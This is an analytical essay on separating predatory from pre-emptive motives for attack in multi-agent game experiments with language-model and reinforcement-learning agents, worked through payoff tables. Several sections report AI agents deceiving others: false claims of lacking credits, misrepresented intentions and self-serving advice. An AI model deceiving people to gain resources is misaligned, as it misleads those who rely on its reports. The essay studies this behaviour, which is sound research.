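The fall fits the idea that insecurity drove the conflict. However, the researchers wrote self-interest and a desire for status into the prompt and gave each agent a score for aggressiveness. The early robberies are therefore poor evidence of what the model would do without those instructions. Submission also changed the rules of robbery, because subordinates couldn't refuse a superior's demands.

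### The same payoffs in different words

In the two-agent test, GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83.3 to 16.7 per cent when the prompt included the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game." The added sentence changed neither how much energy actions used nor what an agent gained by killing its neighbour. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the attacks made without it may have reflected genuine survival instincts rather than strategic play. But the model may equally have been continuing a familiar kind of survival story without the sentence and a friendlier game with it.

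The fall itself is also uncertain. If GPT-4o had six trials under each prompt, it attacked in five under one and one under the other. Given six attacks in twelve trials, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8 per cent of the time if the sentence had no effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked equally often under both prompts. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the paper's table shows attacks only under the standard prompt, but the text reports the reverse.

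The standard prompt told agents that they could "attack and kill" others. In preliminary tests, the agents behaved in much the same way when the researchers replaced this phrase with "attack and eliminate" or just "attack".

Mohammadi and Yavari found that wording had a clearer effect. Adding moral and emotional directions to the prompt cut the number of times Qwen 2.5 72B tapped the grid in the scarce condition from 31.3 to 20.8. Messages that described guilt after harmful acts and satisfaction after helpful ones cut it to 6.9. Again, the power an agent gained from the grid stayed the same. With the moral directions alone, some agents planned to tap the grid first and make amends later. Mohammadi and Yavari also describe the models in *Survival Games*, where human and AI characters compete for scarce food, as highly susceptible to manipulation through prompts.

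Experimenters who want to measure greed and fear in language-model agents therefore have to hold the wording constant while they change the payoffs.

### Reasons for a first strike

The game in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) had no food. In each period, two agents chose between attacking and doing nothing, and any attack ended the game. The prompt ranked the outcomes for an agent from best to worst: attacking a peaceful agent, mutual peace, mutual attack, and doing nothing while the other attacks. This ranking (T > R > P > S) makes the game a Prisoner's Dilemma, which contains both greed and fear. The prompt gave no numbers, so neither the agents nor an observer could tell whether greed or fear was larger.

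Each of four models played 20 games of each version, making 80 games per version. Chupilkin gives no version numbers for Gemini or Sonnet. The table shows the percentage of games that ended in war. The rates for each model were calculated from the differences and averages he reports.

| Version of the game | All models | GPT-5 | Gemini | GPT-5 Mini | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown length | 65 | 95 | 90 | 75 | 0 |
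| Three agents, unknown length | 81.3 | 100 | 100 | 95 | 30 |
| Two agents, known to last 10 periods | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Two agents, unknown length, with messages | 42.5 | 90 | 50 | 30 | 0 |

Every version stopped after 10 periods if nobody attacked. The rise from 65 to 100 per cent therefore came entirely from telling the agents when the game would end. Many of them reasoned backwards: an agent has nothing to lose by attacking in the last period, so agents can't rely on peace in the period before it, and so on back to the first.

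None of the attacks could be retaliation, because the first attack ended the game. An agent could act defensively only by attacking pre-emptively. In the basic version, 51 of the 52 wars began in the first period, when the agents had no experience of each other.

In the version with messaging, agents could read each other's messages only from the second period, but 33 of the 34 wars began in the first. Nearly all of the reduction in war must therefore have come from first-period choices, before either agent had received any reassurance. Knowing that they could communicate, or writing a peaceful message themselves, may have made the agents more willing to wait.

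The payoffs make both greed and fear reasons to attack, so only the agents' written explanations could separate the two motives, and often they don't. In a three-agent game, GPT-5 wrote that attacking would bring its best outcome if the others stayed peaceful and avoid its worst if any of them attacked. This describes the payoffs correctly and includes both motives, but it doesn't show which mattered more.

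Chupilkin sorted the agents' reasons by recurring phrases. In the basic version, 27.9 per cent were precautionary or pre-emptive, and 50.8 per cent were about cooperating because the game might continue. But the scheme had no category for gain, so it couldn't show how often agents attacked out of greed.

The percentages also mostly reflect reasons given for peaceful choices, not attacks. If each agent wrote one reason per period, the basic version produced 666 reasons, of which only 79 accompanied an attack. About 186 were precautionary, based on the danger of being attacked, so at least 107 of those accompanied a decision to do nothing.

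### How far to trust a stated reason

The reason a model gives may also have had no influence on its choice. Chupilkin asked models for an action first, then a message, then the reasoning. Language models write their output in order, so a model that fills in the fields as listed chooses its action before it writes the reason. Masumori and Ikegami asked for thoughts before the action, so the written reason could influence the choice. Even then, a model can write a plausible reason that had little to do with what it did.

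Chupilkin warns against treating the reasons agents give as a view of hidden mental states. He considers them useful because they change systematically with the game. For example, reasoning backwards from the last period made up 1.2 per cent of entries in the basic version and 27.3 per cent when agents knew the game's length. This increase shows that the models took in the new information, but it is weaker evidence about motive, because an agent that has just read about a ten-period limit is likely to mention it in any explanation.

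Messages to other agents are less trustworthy still, because the sender may gain by misleading them. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) cites several studies in which agents misrepresented their intentions without being told to. In *The Energy Society* (2026), each agent had a limited budget that shrank whenever it generated text, and it stopped operating when the budget ran out. Agents advised one another on what to do each day, and when they were competing, they sometimes gave advice that benefited themselves.

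### Checking reasons against a record of events

An agent's stated reason is better evidence when researchers can compare it with what happened. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) kept a complete log of a simulated town and used newer models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5-mini. They chose these models partly for their low cost, so even this experiment doesn't show how the strongest models of 2026 behave.

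Ten agents lived in each of five towns for up to 15 days. Each of four towns used one model for all its agents, and the fifth used a mixture. The agents' energy fell constantly, and they died if it reached zero. They needed credits to recharge. They could punch others, steal credits or burn buildings, although all three were illegal.

The all-Claude town had no crimes. Fortune (2026) reports 683 crimes in the all-Gemini town and two in the all-GPT-5-mini town. The GPT-5-mini town lasted only seven days because its agents neglected their survival. All the agents in the Grok town died within four days, after many attacks. These figures come from one representative run of each town, though Akkil and colleagues saw the same broad pattern in repeated runs.

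The towns began with the same resources, so the differences don't measure the effect of scarcity. The prompt also gave agents a reason to be violent that had nothing to do with food or safety. Each agent had a need for "influence", and the prompt listed punching and intimidating others among the ways to restore it, though it also called violence criminal. One role, the conflict mediator, came with instructions to create productive conflict.

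In the log, some agents said they had no credits left and would soon shut down, and asked others to send them one, although the town's ledger showed that they still had credits. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 such false claims in the all-Claude town, where nobody had committed a crime, seven in the mixed town, four in the Grok town and three in the Gemini town. Researchers should therefore check an agent's claim that it needs energy to survive, since the claim may be true or the agent may be asking for more than it needs.

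Reading the text without the log can also make honest agents look deceptive. The researchers first had another language model search the agents' actions for deception. It marked some true reports of theft and arson as lies, and only 12 of the 28 cases it flagged in the mixed town held up when checked against the records.

The order of attacks in the log can help identify retaliation. On the first day in the Grok town, an agent called Blackbox punched Anchor, the conflict mediator, and said "Pay for that." Anchor punched back within the same minute. About an hour later, Flora threatened Anchor and stole its credits, and Anchor immediately threatened Flora and demanded double the amount back. Anchor's responses fit retaliation because each followed an attack by the agent it targeted. Blackbox's words also suggest retaliation, but the published account includes no earlier attack by Anchor.

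The clearest case is Kade, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 that committed no crimes in 1,826 actions in the all-Claude town. In the mixed town, Flora, which ran on Gemini there, burned down Kade's home twice and the shared library twice. On the tenth day, Kade confronted Flora about the fires, threatened it and stole from it twice. These were Kade's only three offences in 4,122 actions.

Akkil and colleagues interpret Kade's behavior as an agent adopting the norms of a more violent population. Retaliation fits the details at least as well, because Kade targeted only the agent that had burned its home and gave a reason that matches the log. Kade may also have stolen partly for gain, since the thefts brought it credits that it needed to recharge.

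## Which payoff rules change greed, fear or both

Kade's thefts could serve both revenge and gain because thieves in the town kept what they stole. If stolen credits had vanished, the same thefts would have looked much more like retaliation. The motives an attack can serve depend on the game's rules, so an experimenter who wants to separate predation from defence can start by changing those rules. However, many of the obvious changes affect both greed and fear.

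A small example makes it possible to check one rule at a time. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published result.

### One round at an apple patch

Two agents share a patch that yields 0.4 apples per step, and each can eat at most 0.3 per step. To attack, an agent spends 5 steps aiming instead of eating. Its rival then leaves the game for 25 steps, the removal time in Gallego's version of Gathering. If both agents aim, a coin flip decides which one leaves. A round lasts 30 steps.

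Two peaceful agents each eat 0.2 apples per step for 30 steps, so R is 6. An attacker with a peaceful rival eats nothing for 5 steps while it aims, then 0.3 apples per step for 25 steps, so T is 7.5. Its victim has the patch to itself for the first 5 steps and eats 0.3 apples per step before it has to leave, so S is 1.5. When both attack, the winner gets 7.5 apples and the loser gets none, so P is 3.75 on average. Greed (T − R) is therefore 1.5 and fear (P − S) is 2.25, and the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

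Each of the other rows in this table changes one rule and leaves the rest alone.

| Rule | R | T | S | P | Greed | Fear | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting rules | 6 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 3.75 | 1.5 | 2.25 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| Patch yields 1 apple per step | 9 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 3.75 | −1.5 | 2.25 | Stag Hunt |
| Half the patch closes while an agent is away | 6 | 5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | −1 | 1 | Stag Hunt |
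| Two attackers remove each other | 6 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | −1.5 | Chicken |

A richer patch removes greed without changing fear. A lone agent can't eat more than 0.3 apples per step, so extra apples are worth something only when both agents are present. Between 0.3 and 0.6 apples per step, greed is 7.5 minus 15 times the supply, and fear stays at 2.25. Varying scarcity within that range would therefore test predation without also changing fear.

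By contrast, scarcity raised fear as well on the patch used earlier to illustrate the Gathering results, mainly because of a small difference in the assumption about how fast the victim eats while its attacker aims. If the victim here kept eating at 0.2 per step during that time, S would be 1 and fear would be 2.75 under the starting rules, compared with 2.25 on the rich patch. Whether scarcity changes fear can therefore depend on whether a peaceful agent eats faster when its neighbour stops to aim, which an experimenter could measure directly.

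In the third row, the attacker gets only its own half of the patch while its rival is away. Greed falls below zero because the attack frees no apples and takes 5 steps that the attacker could have spent eating. Something similar happens in Predator Prey, a group of Melting Pot games in which predators hunt agents that gather food. Agapiou and colleagues note that a predator earns nothing for eating another predator but may do so to get rid of a competitor. But on one map, the prey have to escape through a narrow passage, which is easier when fewer predators guard it, so a predator that eats its rival there also loses a helper.

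The rule in the last row removes fear and leaves greed unchanged. An agent has to leave whether or not it shoots back, so shooting back no longer protects it, and an agent that does so gives up the 1.5 apples it could have eaten first. The rule removes fear only if neither agent can shoot early.

### Removal time is also the attacker's prize

The removal time that Leibo and colleagues called "conflict cost" harms only the victim, since the attacker benefits from the attack while the victim is out of the game.

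Longer removals make longer rounds, so the fair comparison is per step. If removal lasts m steps and the other starting rules stay the same,

greed per step = 0.10 × (m − 10) / (m + 5)

fear per step = 0.15 × (m − 10) / (m + 5).

Increasing the removal time from 25 to 100 steps raises greed from 0.05 to 0.086 apples per step and fear from 0.075 to 0.129. Fear is one and a half times greed at every removal time above 10 steps, and below 10 steps there is no reason to attack. Because greed and fear rise in proportion, varying the removal time on this patch cannot show which motive matters more.

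The ratio is constant only because of the particular numbers used. With a supply of 0.5 apples per step, removals lasting between 10 and 25 steps create fear without greed, and longer ones create both. But the general problem remains, because a longer removal gives the shooter more time alone and makes the victim lose more.

One way to avoid this problem is to combine two of the rules above, so that removal time would change only fear. If half the patch closes whenever an agent is away, greed is −1 apple per round whatever the removal time, because the attacker always loses 5 steps of eating and never gains extra apples. Fear is 0.1m − 1.5, where m is the removal time in steps, so it rises from 1 to 8.5 apples per round as m goes from 25 to 100. None of the Gathering experiments described here used this combination.

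The nominal removal time can also understate how long a victim is kept from the apples. In the apple orchard that Guo and colleagues built for language-model agents, a hit sends the target back to a starting point and stops it acting for 12 steps, after which it has to walk back. On the invented patch, 12 steps away would give a greed of only 0.2 apples per round and a fear of 0.3. Adding a 13-step walk would return both to their starting values, provided the victim found nothing to eat on the way. Moving the starting points could therefore change the incentive to attack without any change to the beam.

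Permanent removal, the rule in Melting Pot's Territory games, makes the timing of an attack matter much more. Suppose an agent removed from the invented patch never returns, and n steps of the episode are left when aiming starts. Greed is then 0.1n − 1.5 and fear is 0.15n − 2.25. At the start of a 1,000-step episode they are 98.5 and about 148 apples, and with 15 steps left both are zero. A learner that discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step would value them at about 8.5 and 12.8 at the start, but it would still have good reason to shoot early. Both a greedy agent and a fearful one would shoot early under this rule, so early shooting is weak evidence of motive.

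### Loot, destroyed property and the price of a shot

Many games, unlike Gathering, reward a hit directly. The effect depends on where the reward comes from.

If an agent earns a bounty of 1 point for removing another, T rises to 8.5, and P rises by half a point because an agent wins half its duels. Greed becomes 2.5 and fear becomes 2.75. If the agent instead takes the point from its victim, T still rises to 8.5 and S falls by 1, but P stays the same because the gains and losses in a duel cancel out. Greed is then 2.5 and fear is 3.25. So a bounty increases greed more than fear, while theft increases both equally.

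Either rule can make scarcity irrelevant. On the rich patch, where greed was −1.5, a bounty of 2 points would make it worth attacking a harmless neighbour even when there are more apples than anyone could eat. Conclusions from Gathering therefore may not hold in games where killers eat their victims or take their energy.

Agapiou and colleagues used an extreme form of bounty to train opponents for Paintball, a Melting Pot game between two teams. In the King of the Hill version, a team scores by controlling the middle of the map. For some of the opponents, the researchers replaced that reward with 1 point for each hit made while the agent's team held the hill. These agents learned to go into the other team's base and hit players as soon as they appeared. They were rewarded only for hits, although their behavior could look like an effort to keep a dangerous enemy from leaving its base.

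Taking property raises both greed and fear, while destroying it raises only fear. Suppose each agent on the patch also owns a wall worth 1 point. If an attacker captures its victim's wall, which is theft, greed is 2.5 and fear is 3.25. If the attack destroys the wall, greed stays at 1.5 because the attacker gains nothing from it, but fear rises to 2.75 because the victim still loses it. Territory contains both rules, since shooting a wall destroys it and shooting its owner leaves it free for others to claim. An invader that breaks in and then removes the owner destroys some walls and frees the rest to be claimed.

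A charge for aiming reduces T and P by the same amount and leaves R and S alone. Greed and fear therefore fall equally, and a charge that removes only one of them leaves the one that was larger to begin with. On the starting patch, where fear is larger, a charge of 2 points gives a greed of −0.5 and a fear of 0.25, so an agent can still gain by attacking only because its rival may attack. A charge of 1 leaves both motives in place and a charge of 3 removes both. An experimenter would need to estimate both greed and fear before setting the charge.

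### Harm that an attack can't prevent

Making attacks more painful for the victim increases fear in this sense only if the victim can reduce the harm by attacking.

In Coingame, two agents, one red and one blue, pick up coins on a small grid. Each coin is worth 1 point to whoever takes it, but, as Kong and colleagues explain, taking a coin of the other agent's colour makes that agent lose 2 points. In a simplified round where each agent has one chance to take a coin of the other's colour, T is 1, S is −2 and P is −1 relative to mutual restraint, so greed and fear are both 1. Raising the damage from 2 points to 20 lowers S to −20 and P to −19, but fear is still 1 because taking the other agent's coin doesn't stop it from taking yours.

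The 50-point fines in Harvest work similarly, because firing first doesn't stop the other agent from firing back. The shooter loses 1 point for each fine it imposes. Leaving aside any effect on later behaviour, greed and fear are therefore both −1, and a self-interested agent has no reason to fire, even though its target would lose 50 points.

On the apple patch, by contrast, shooting offers protection, because an agent that fights back has an even chance of staying. An extra penalty for having to leave is about the simplest way to raise fear alone. If the penalty is 2 points, S falls by 2 but P falls by only 1, so fear rises from 2.25 to 3.25. Greed stays the same because an attacker with a peaceful rival never has to leave.

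### The Civilization Game

The Civilization Game has separate amounts for the gain from invading and the loss from being invaded, so it looks ideal for separating greed from fear. Long (2019) built it for an undergraduate thesis, *Escaping the State of Nature*, to model Thomas Hobbes's account of life without government. Up to four agents take turns moving on a small grid and claim each square they step on. On its turn, an agent earns one point for every square it holds. It earns 10 more for stepping onto another agent's square, and loses 25 if it has been invaded since its last turn.

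Long made the penalty larger than the bonus to reflect Hobbes's view that people dread being invaded more than they enjoy the profits of invading. To measure the resulting game, he estimated an empirical payoff matrix, as Leibo and colleagues had done for Gathering. He classed policies with fewer than 5 invasions per hundred moves as cooperative and those with more than 15 as defecting. In one run, R was 0.459, T was 0.446, S was 0.426 and P was 0.455. Greed was therefore −0.013 and fear was 0.029, which made the game a Stag Hunt, though the payoff for mutual cooperation was only 0.004 higher than for mutual defection.

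About two thirds of the 15 runs were Stag Hunts. A third had positive greed, and nearly all had some fear. Long attributes this to the penalty being more than twice the bonus.

However, in a simplified round where each agent has one chance to invade the other and farming income is left out, T is 10, S is −25 and P is −15, so greed and fear are both 10. The penalty cancels out of the fear calculation, as the damage did in Coingame, because invading a neighbour doesn't stop the neighbour from invading. Raising the bonus would increase greed and fear equally, and raising the penalty would change neither.

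So the fear that Long measured probably came from somewhere else, likely the rules for cooperation. His cooperative agents had learned in a version of the game with regular votes. If a majority voted to "defer", every agent stayed where it was for a round and received a bonus. If the vote failed, those that had voted to defer lost 10 points. A cooperator facing a defector could lose those points repeatedly, which would lower S. Two cooperators would collect the bonus, which would raise R and so reduce greed. Long mentions deferral bonuses when he explains the matrix, so the votes seem to have been held during these matches.

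Every reported run used a bonus of 10 and a penalty of 25, so the differences among the 15 runs came from chance. The thesis states that a higher ratio of bonus to penalty turns the game into a Prisoner's Dilemma, but it reports no test of this and lists changes to the rewards as future work. The Civilization Game is still a useful idea for an experiment, but to separate greed from fear it would need a rule under which invading a neighbour makes that neighbour less able to invade.

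### Predatory and pre-emptive motives

A formal economic model in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2008 working paper; journal article 2010) has the same two differences in payoff. In every period, two groups each decide whether to stay peaceful or launch a surprise attack. Peace continues until somebody attacks, and then each side receives a fixed payoff that depends on who struck first.

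They call the gain from attacking a consistently peaceful opponent the predatory incentive and the gain from attacking a consistently aggressive one the pre-emptive incentive. If lasting peace is worth R, these are T − R and P − S, the same quantities as greed and fear. They also assume T > P > S, so fear is always positive and Chicken can't occur.

The model adds a rule for when fear matters. If both sides know exactly what peace is worth, peace can last whenever greed is zero or less. Fear plays no part, because in a peaceful equilibrium neither side expects an attack. Fear matters when each side has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the value of peace. A side whose estimate is barely high enough for peace has to worry that the other's estimate is a little lower and that the other will attack, so it needs a higher estimate before it stays peaceful. The other side knows this and does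 the same.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel show that peace between two equal sides then survives only if greed plus fear is less than zero, even when the errors become vanishingly small. Equivalently, staying peaceful must be the better choice against a rival that is as likely to attack as not.

The rich apple patch fails this test because its greed (−1.5) and fear (2.25) add up to 0.75. Peace is possible there, but an agent does better by attacking once the chance of being attacked exceeds 40 per cent. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to independent learners, because they don't reason about each other's estimates. But it does suggest that peace is unreliable in a Stag Hunt with a lot of fear, even though no agent would gain by attacking a neighbour that won't attack.

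The model also shows why stronger weapons can increase one motive while reducing the other. These invented payoffs follow its assumptions, with lasting peace worth 10.

| Weapons on both sides | T | P | S | Greed | Fear | Greed plus fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 7 | 5 | 3 | −3 | 2 | −1 |
| Medium | 6 | 3 | −3 | −4 | 6 | 2 |
| Heavy | 0 | −9 | −10 | −10 | 1 | −9 |

Heavier weapons make war worse for both sides, so greed falls with each row of the table. Fear rises at first, because medium weapons hurt a side caught by surprise much more than one that is already fighting. With heavy weapons, both sides face ruin however the war starts, so fear falls. Peace holds with light or heavy weapons but breaks down with medium ones. The same could happen in a simulated world if a stronger beam did most of its damage to agents that weren't ready for it.

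Chassang and Padró i Miquel also consider peacekeepers who arrive after a delay, and they assume that an attacker gains at first and then suffers as the war continues. If both sides know what peace is worth, ending the war early spares the attacker the later losses and makes attack more tempting, so "conflict cost" would be a good name for the length of such a war. Removal time in Gathering has the opposite effect. The shooter's costs come first and its gains later, so bringing the victim back early makes attack less tempting.

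### Ground that makes its holder stronger

In Paintball, unlike the other games described here, agents paint the ground with the same beam they use to hit opponents. An agent normally has 2 units of health, but it can build up to 3 on its own team's colour and drops to 1 on the other team's. Agents also can't walk across the other team's paint until they have painted over it. Taking ground therefore makes an agent both safer and better at fighting, so a shot at the floor may be preparation for defence or attack.

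Only one team can control the hill at a time, so the teams can't both gain from peace and the game isn't itself a social dilemma. But the rule is easy to add to the apple patch. Suppose each hit takes 2.5 steps to land and removes one unit of health, so an agent with normal health still leaves after 5 steps. One agent, the holder, and its rival both stand on the holder's colour.

The holder now needs only 2.5 steps to remove a peaceful rival, which raises its greed from 1.5 to 2. The rival needs 7.5 steps to remove a peaceful holder, so its greed falls to 1. If both fight, the holder always wins. Fighting back gains the holder 5.25 apples over the 27.5-step exchange but loses the rival 0.75, because the rival will have to leave anyway and could spend the time until then eating. The holder is safer but has the higher "fear", so the payoff difference can depart from the everyday meaning of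 the word.

With a supply of 0.5 apples per step, the holder's greed is 0.625 and its rival's is −0.625, so only the holder has a predatory motive. Under the conditions that Demir and colleagues give for unequal players, greed is present only if both agents have it, so the patch would count as having none. Studies of attack between unequal players therefore need to report the two agents separately.

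*Defensive Weapons and Defensive Alliances* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2008) examines a similar problem with missile shields. A shield protects a country from surprise attack, which may reduce its need to strike first. It also protects an aggressor from retaliation, which makes predation more attractive. The paper suggests that the second effect outweighs the first when countries are patient, unless the shield is far more useful to a country caught by surprise than to one already at war. Painted ground on the apple patch does not meet that condition, because it gives a holder that fights back 3.75 more apples than before and one that keeps eating only 0.75 more.

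They find a better remedy in alliances that help a member only if somebody else attacks it first. Such help gives the member less reason to strike first and doesn't protect it if it does. This works only if outsiders can see who started the fight, which can be hard between countries but is easy in a simulation.

A game could copy it by compensating any agent that has to leave without having fired. On the starting patch, an award of 2 points raises S to 3.5 and cuts fear to 0.25, while greed stays at 1.5. If attacks continued at the same rate, fear would be a poor explanation for them. The award would have to stay below 4.5 points, or agents would do better as victims than at peace.

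### Games with the payoffs written in

Designers can also set greed and fear directly. Kong and colleagues use two grid games that come close to isolating either greed or fear. In the first, an agent can catch a hare alone for 1 point or a stag with a partner for 10 points, shared between them. For two agents, greed is −4 and fear is 1. In the second, clearing a snowdrift gives every agent 6 points, but the agent that clears it loses 4. If two agents share the work evenly, greed is 2 and fear is −2.

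Melting Pot includes a family of games called "in the Matrix". Agents walk around collecting tokens that stand for the choices in a classic matrix game, and when one hits another with a beam, both receive payoffs from the matrix. Each agent plays a mix of the choices, in proportion to the tokens it holds. An agent that starts with one token of each kind and picks up three more for defection holds four defection tokens out of five, so defection has a weight of 0.8. The versions for Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt share the same rules for movement and collection. An experimenter could change fear by lowering S in the matrix and keeping everything else the same.

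The drawback of this control is that the beam no longer represents an attack. Firing it just settles the encounter, after which both agents leave for a few steps. Defection in these games depends on what an agent has collected, and in Kong's games it means hunting alone or leaving the work to others. Researchers can use both sets of games to study how learners respond to greed and fear in general, but not why an agent would choose to remove its neighbour.

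### The rules compared

The table lists what each rule does on the apple patch. The effects could differ in games with other numbers.

| Rule | Greed | Fear |
|---|---|---|
| More apples than one agent can eat | Falls | Stays the same, or falls if victims don't speed up |
| Part of the patch closes while an agent is away | Falls | Falls by half as much |
| Two attackers remove each other | Stays the same | Falls below zero |
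| Longer or permanent removal | Rises | Rises |
| Longer removal, with half the patch closed | Stays the same per round | Rises |
| Bounty for removing an agent | Rises | Rises by half as much |
| Loot taken from the victim's score | Rises | Rises equally |
| Attack destroys the victim's property | Stays the same | Rises |
| Charge for aiming | Falls | Falls equally |
| Extra loss for an agent that has to leave | Stays the same | Rises |
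| Compensation for peaceful victims | Stays the same | Falls |
| Harm that attacking can't prevent | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| Ground that strengthens its holder | Rises for the holder, falls for its rival | Rises for the holder, falls for its rival |

The example leaves out a lot. Its agents decide at the start of a round whether to attack, whereas a real agent can notice a rival taking aim and run away or shoot back. Its apples also appear at a fixed rate, unlike those in the commons game, where removing a rival would save apples and so raise T.

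A third agent adds an incentive to let someone else attack, which a two-by-two table of greed and fear can't represent. Suppose three agents share 0.6 apples per step, so that each still eats 6 in a peaceful round. If one of them removes another, it collects 7.5, as before. The bystander collects 9, because it eats at full speed throughout and never stops to aim. Each agent would gain 1.5 apples by attacking, but 3 by being the bystander.

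## Which opponents, sightlines and measures tell defence from predation

A game's payoff rules determine whether greed, fear or both can motivate an attack. When both can, as in most of the dilemmas in Gathering, an observer has to infer from behaviour which one led to an attack. How well that works depends on whom the agent was facing, what it could see before it fired, and what the researchers recorded.

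### Opponents in the Territory tests

If an opponent never attacks, p, the probability of being attacked, is zero, so only greed can make attacking it worthwhile. Melting Pot's Territory games include such opponents. Agapiou and colleagues built 14 test scenarios for the games' three maps, using three types of background agent.

| Background agents | Maps | What they do | How the designers expect focal agents to do well |
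|---|---|---|---|
| Inert | All three | Nothing | Claim more land than usual |
| Tolerant | Inside Out only | Claim a moderate amount of land and sometimes fight back if attacked | Tolerate a single visitor, but claim a large territory when all the neighbours are tolerant |
| Aggressive | All three | Attack neighbours and claim their walls | Defend their land, or flee to unclaimed land |

Each type of opponent appears both as a single visitor to a focal group and as the whole population around one focal agent. The second version helps show whether a focal group responded to an inert visitor, since the group may score well without noticing it. If a focal agent surrounded by inert agents doesn't claim extra land, the group probably didn't respond to the single visitor.

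Agapiou and colleagues plotted the scores as learning curves and gave no figures for individual scenarios. They mention that among four tolerant neighbours, a few trained agents did worse than random, though most did better.

The 2021 version of Territory had no inert or tolerant agents, but the background agents on its Open map were nearly harmless competitors that raced around painting walls and seldom fired. The table gives the average points that Leibo and colleagues reported for focal agents trained on individual rewards, with two comparisons.

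| Focal agents | Nine trained together | Eight with one land-grabber | One among eight land-grabbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3C | 77.3 | 53.1 | 60.4 |
| OPRE | 60.6 | 44.3 | 58.2 |
| V-MPO | 62.6 | 40.5 | 94.2 |
| Trained for the test | – | 45.1 | 60.5 |
| Random actions | 4.8 | 4.7 | 7.5 |

A V-MPO agent scored 50% more among eight land-grabbers than among other V-MPO agents. The designers suggested that an agent in this scenario could either join the scramble or hold one area and fire at anyone who came too close, and they expected the second approach to score higher. An agent playing that way would fire mostly at neighbours that came to claim its walls but seldom fired at anyone. Under the strict definition, most of its attacks would count as predation, even though it was protecting land it had painted. The scores don't show whether the V-MPO agents played this way.

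### What an attack on an inert agent means

In Territory, an agent gains almost nothing by removing an inert neighbour, so shooting one is not clear evidence of predation, even though the neighbour never acts. The inert agent has painted no walls, so its removal frees none, and once a focal agent has broken into the room, it can paint every wall there while the occupant stands still. Shooting the occupant takes at least two steps and helps only if the occupant might become active later. Breaking in is therefore a sign of greed for land, but shooting the agent inside fits caution or habit better.

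The designers' notes on Open are ambiguous in the same way. According to the notes, a focal agent could reasonably claim the whole map if it had removed all its potential competitors at the start. Removing agents because they might compete later is partly a precaution, even if the aim is to claim the whole map.

An attack also shows little about motive if the attacker couldn't tell that its target was harmless. The agents in Gathering have no memory, so they can't know that a rival has stood still for 200 steps. The agents in Territory have memory, and they can also see that the walls around an inert neighbour are still unpainted. But at the start of an episode, they can't yet tell an inert agent from an active one.

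Habit is harder to rule out because focal agents don't learn during the tests, and all their training partners could fire. An agent that learned to shoot any neighbour within range, because such neighbours usually shot first, would also shoot an inert one. A habit that was defensive in training would then look like predation in the test. Melting Pot places few restrictions on training, so researchers could add visibly marked partners that never fire, which would give agents a chance to learn that marked neighbours are safe.

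A more revealing test would use an opponent that competes for the resource but never fires. The agent would gain by removing it, and p would still be zero. The commons-game experiment with a single armed agent met both conditions. The armed agent had also trained with the same unarmed rivals, so its attacks can't have been a defensive habit.

Tolerant agents are also useful because they hold land that an attacker could take. An agent that fires at a tolerant neighbour early in an episode may be guarding against a danger it can't yet judge. Fear is a less likely explanation if it fires after a long peaceful period beside the same neighbour. Researchers could check whether attacks become rarer the longer a neighbour stays peaceful, as they should if fear is the cause. They would need to compare encounters at the same point in the episode, because captured land is worth less as the end approaches.

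### Aggressors that trained beside attackers

The aggressive background agents in the 2022 Territory tests received no reward for hits but trained beside agents that did, so they could have learned to fight in self-defence. A partner with a bonus for hits attacks even when it gains no land, so p is high throughout training. The invented owner from the earlier example of a spreading conflict has a greed of −2 and a fear of 6. If its neighbours attack with probability 0.9, attacking gains it 5.2 points on average. This owner would lose by attacking a harmless neighbour, but among neighbours that attack this often it could become as aggressive as an agent motivated by greed.

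But the background agents also invaded their neighbours and claimed the walls, which fits greed. In similar training for a version of Chicken, Leibo and colleagues put another group of Melting Pot agents, which had no special reward, beside partners that nearly always attacked or nearly always yielded. The agents learned to look for partners that were preparing to yield, and then attacked them. Training beside aggressive partners can therefore produce predators as well as defenders.

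This makes the Territory aggressors a poor stand-in for greedy agents. If a focal population holds its ground against them, it may be deterring a predator or threatening an agent that would have stopped fighting if left alone. The designers tested candidate background agents, usually in 10 to 30 episodes against fixed opponents, but they were checking that agents trained to cause a particular event, such as a hit, did so.

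Placing an aggressor beside a harmless competitor wouldn't on its own show whether its attacks were defence or predation, because it might keep firing out of habit. A better check would be to let the aggressor keep learning beside that competitor. An aggressor that had fought only to protect itself should gradually stop, provided it sometimes tried holding its fire, while one that had fought for land should continue.

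Researchers could also build opponents whose reasons for firing are known. For some scenarios, Agapiou and colleagues trained a network to perform several simple behaviours on command, then wrote a short program that switched between them in response to particular events. One of these agents cleans a polluted river only while others are cleaning it. The same method could produce a Territory agent that fires only at whoever has hit it, and another that fires only at neighbours whose land it can take.

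### Time to see an attack and answer it

In the commons game, a single hit removes an agent, so the victim can't fire back during the same encounter. The standard beam in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* is 20 squares long and 5 wide. An agent sees 20 squares ahead and 10 to each side, so it can hit about a quarter of the area it sees. A rival straight ahead is in range as soon as it comes into view.

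Under these rules, an agent can protect itself with the beam only by firing before it is hit. A fearful agent and a greedy one would both benefit from firing on sight, so the fact that an agent fired first is little evidence of its motive.

The run that went from peace to collapse to conflict used a shorter beam, 10 squares long, so agents could see a rival at distances from which neither could hit the other. Movement at those distances could help tell defence from predation, because a defensive agent can back away while one trying to remove its rival has to move closer. Retreat would be the clearer signal, since an approaching agent may only be going for the apples. The published measures for that run cover harvests, their timing, equality and removals, but not approach or retreat.

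Gathering and the current version of Territory require two hits to remove a player, so a victim is still in play after the first. Whether it can fire back depends on the time between shots. In Gathering, a victim facing away from its attacker needs two steps to turn around and a third to fire. If the attacker can fire on every step, the second hit may land before the victim has finished turning.

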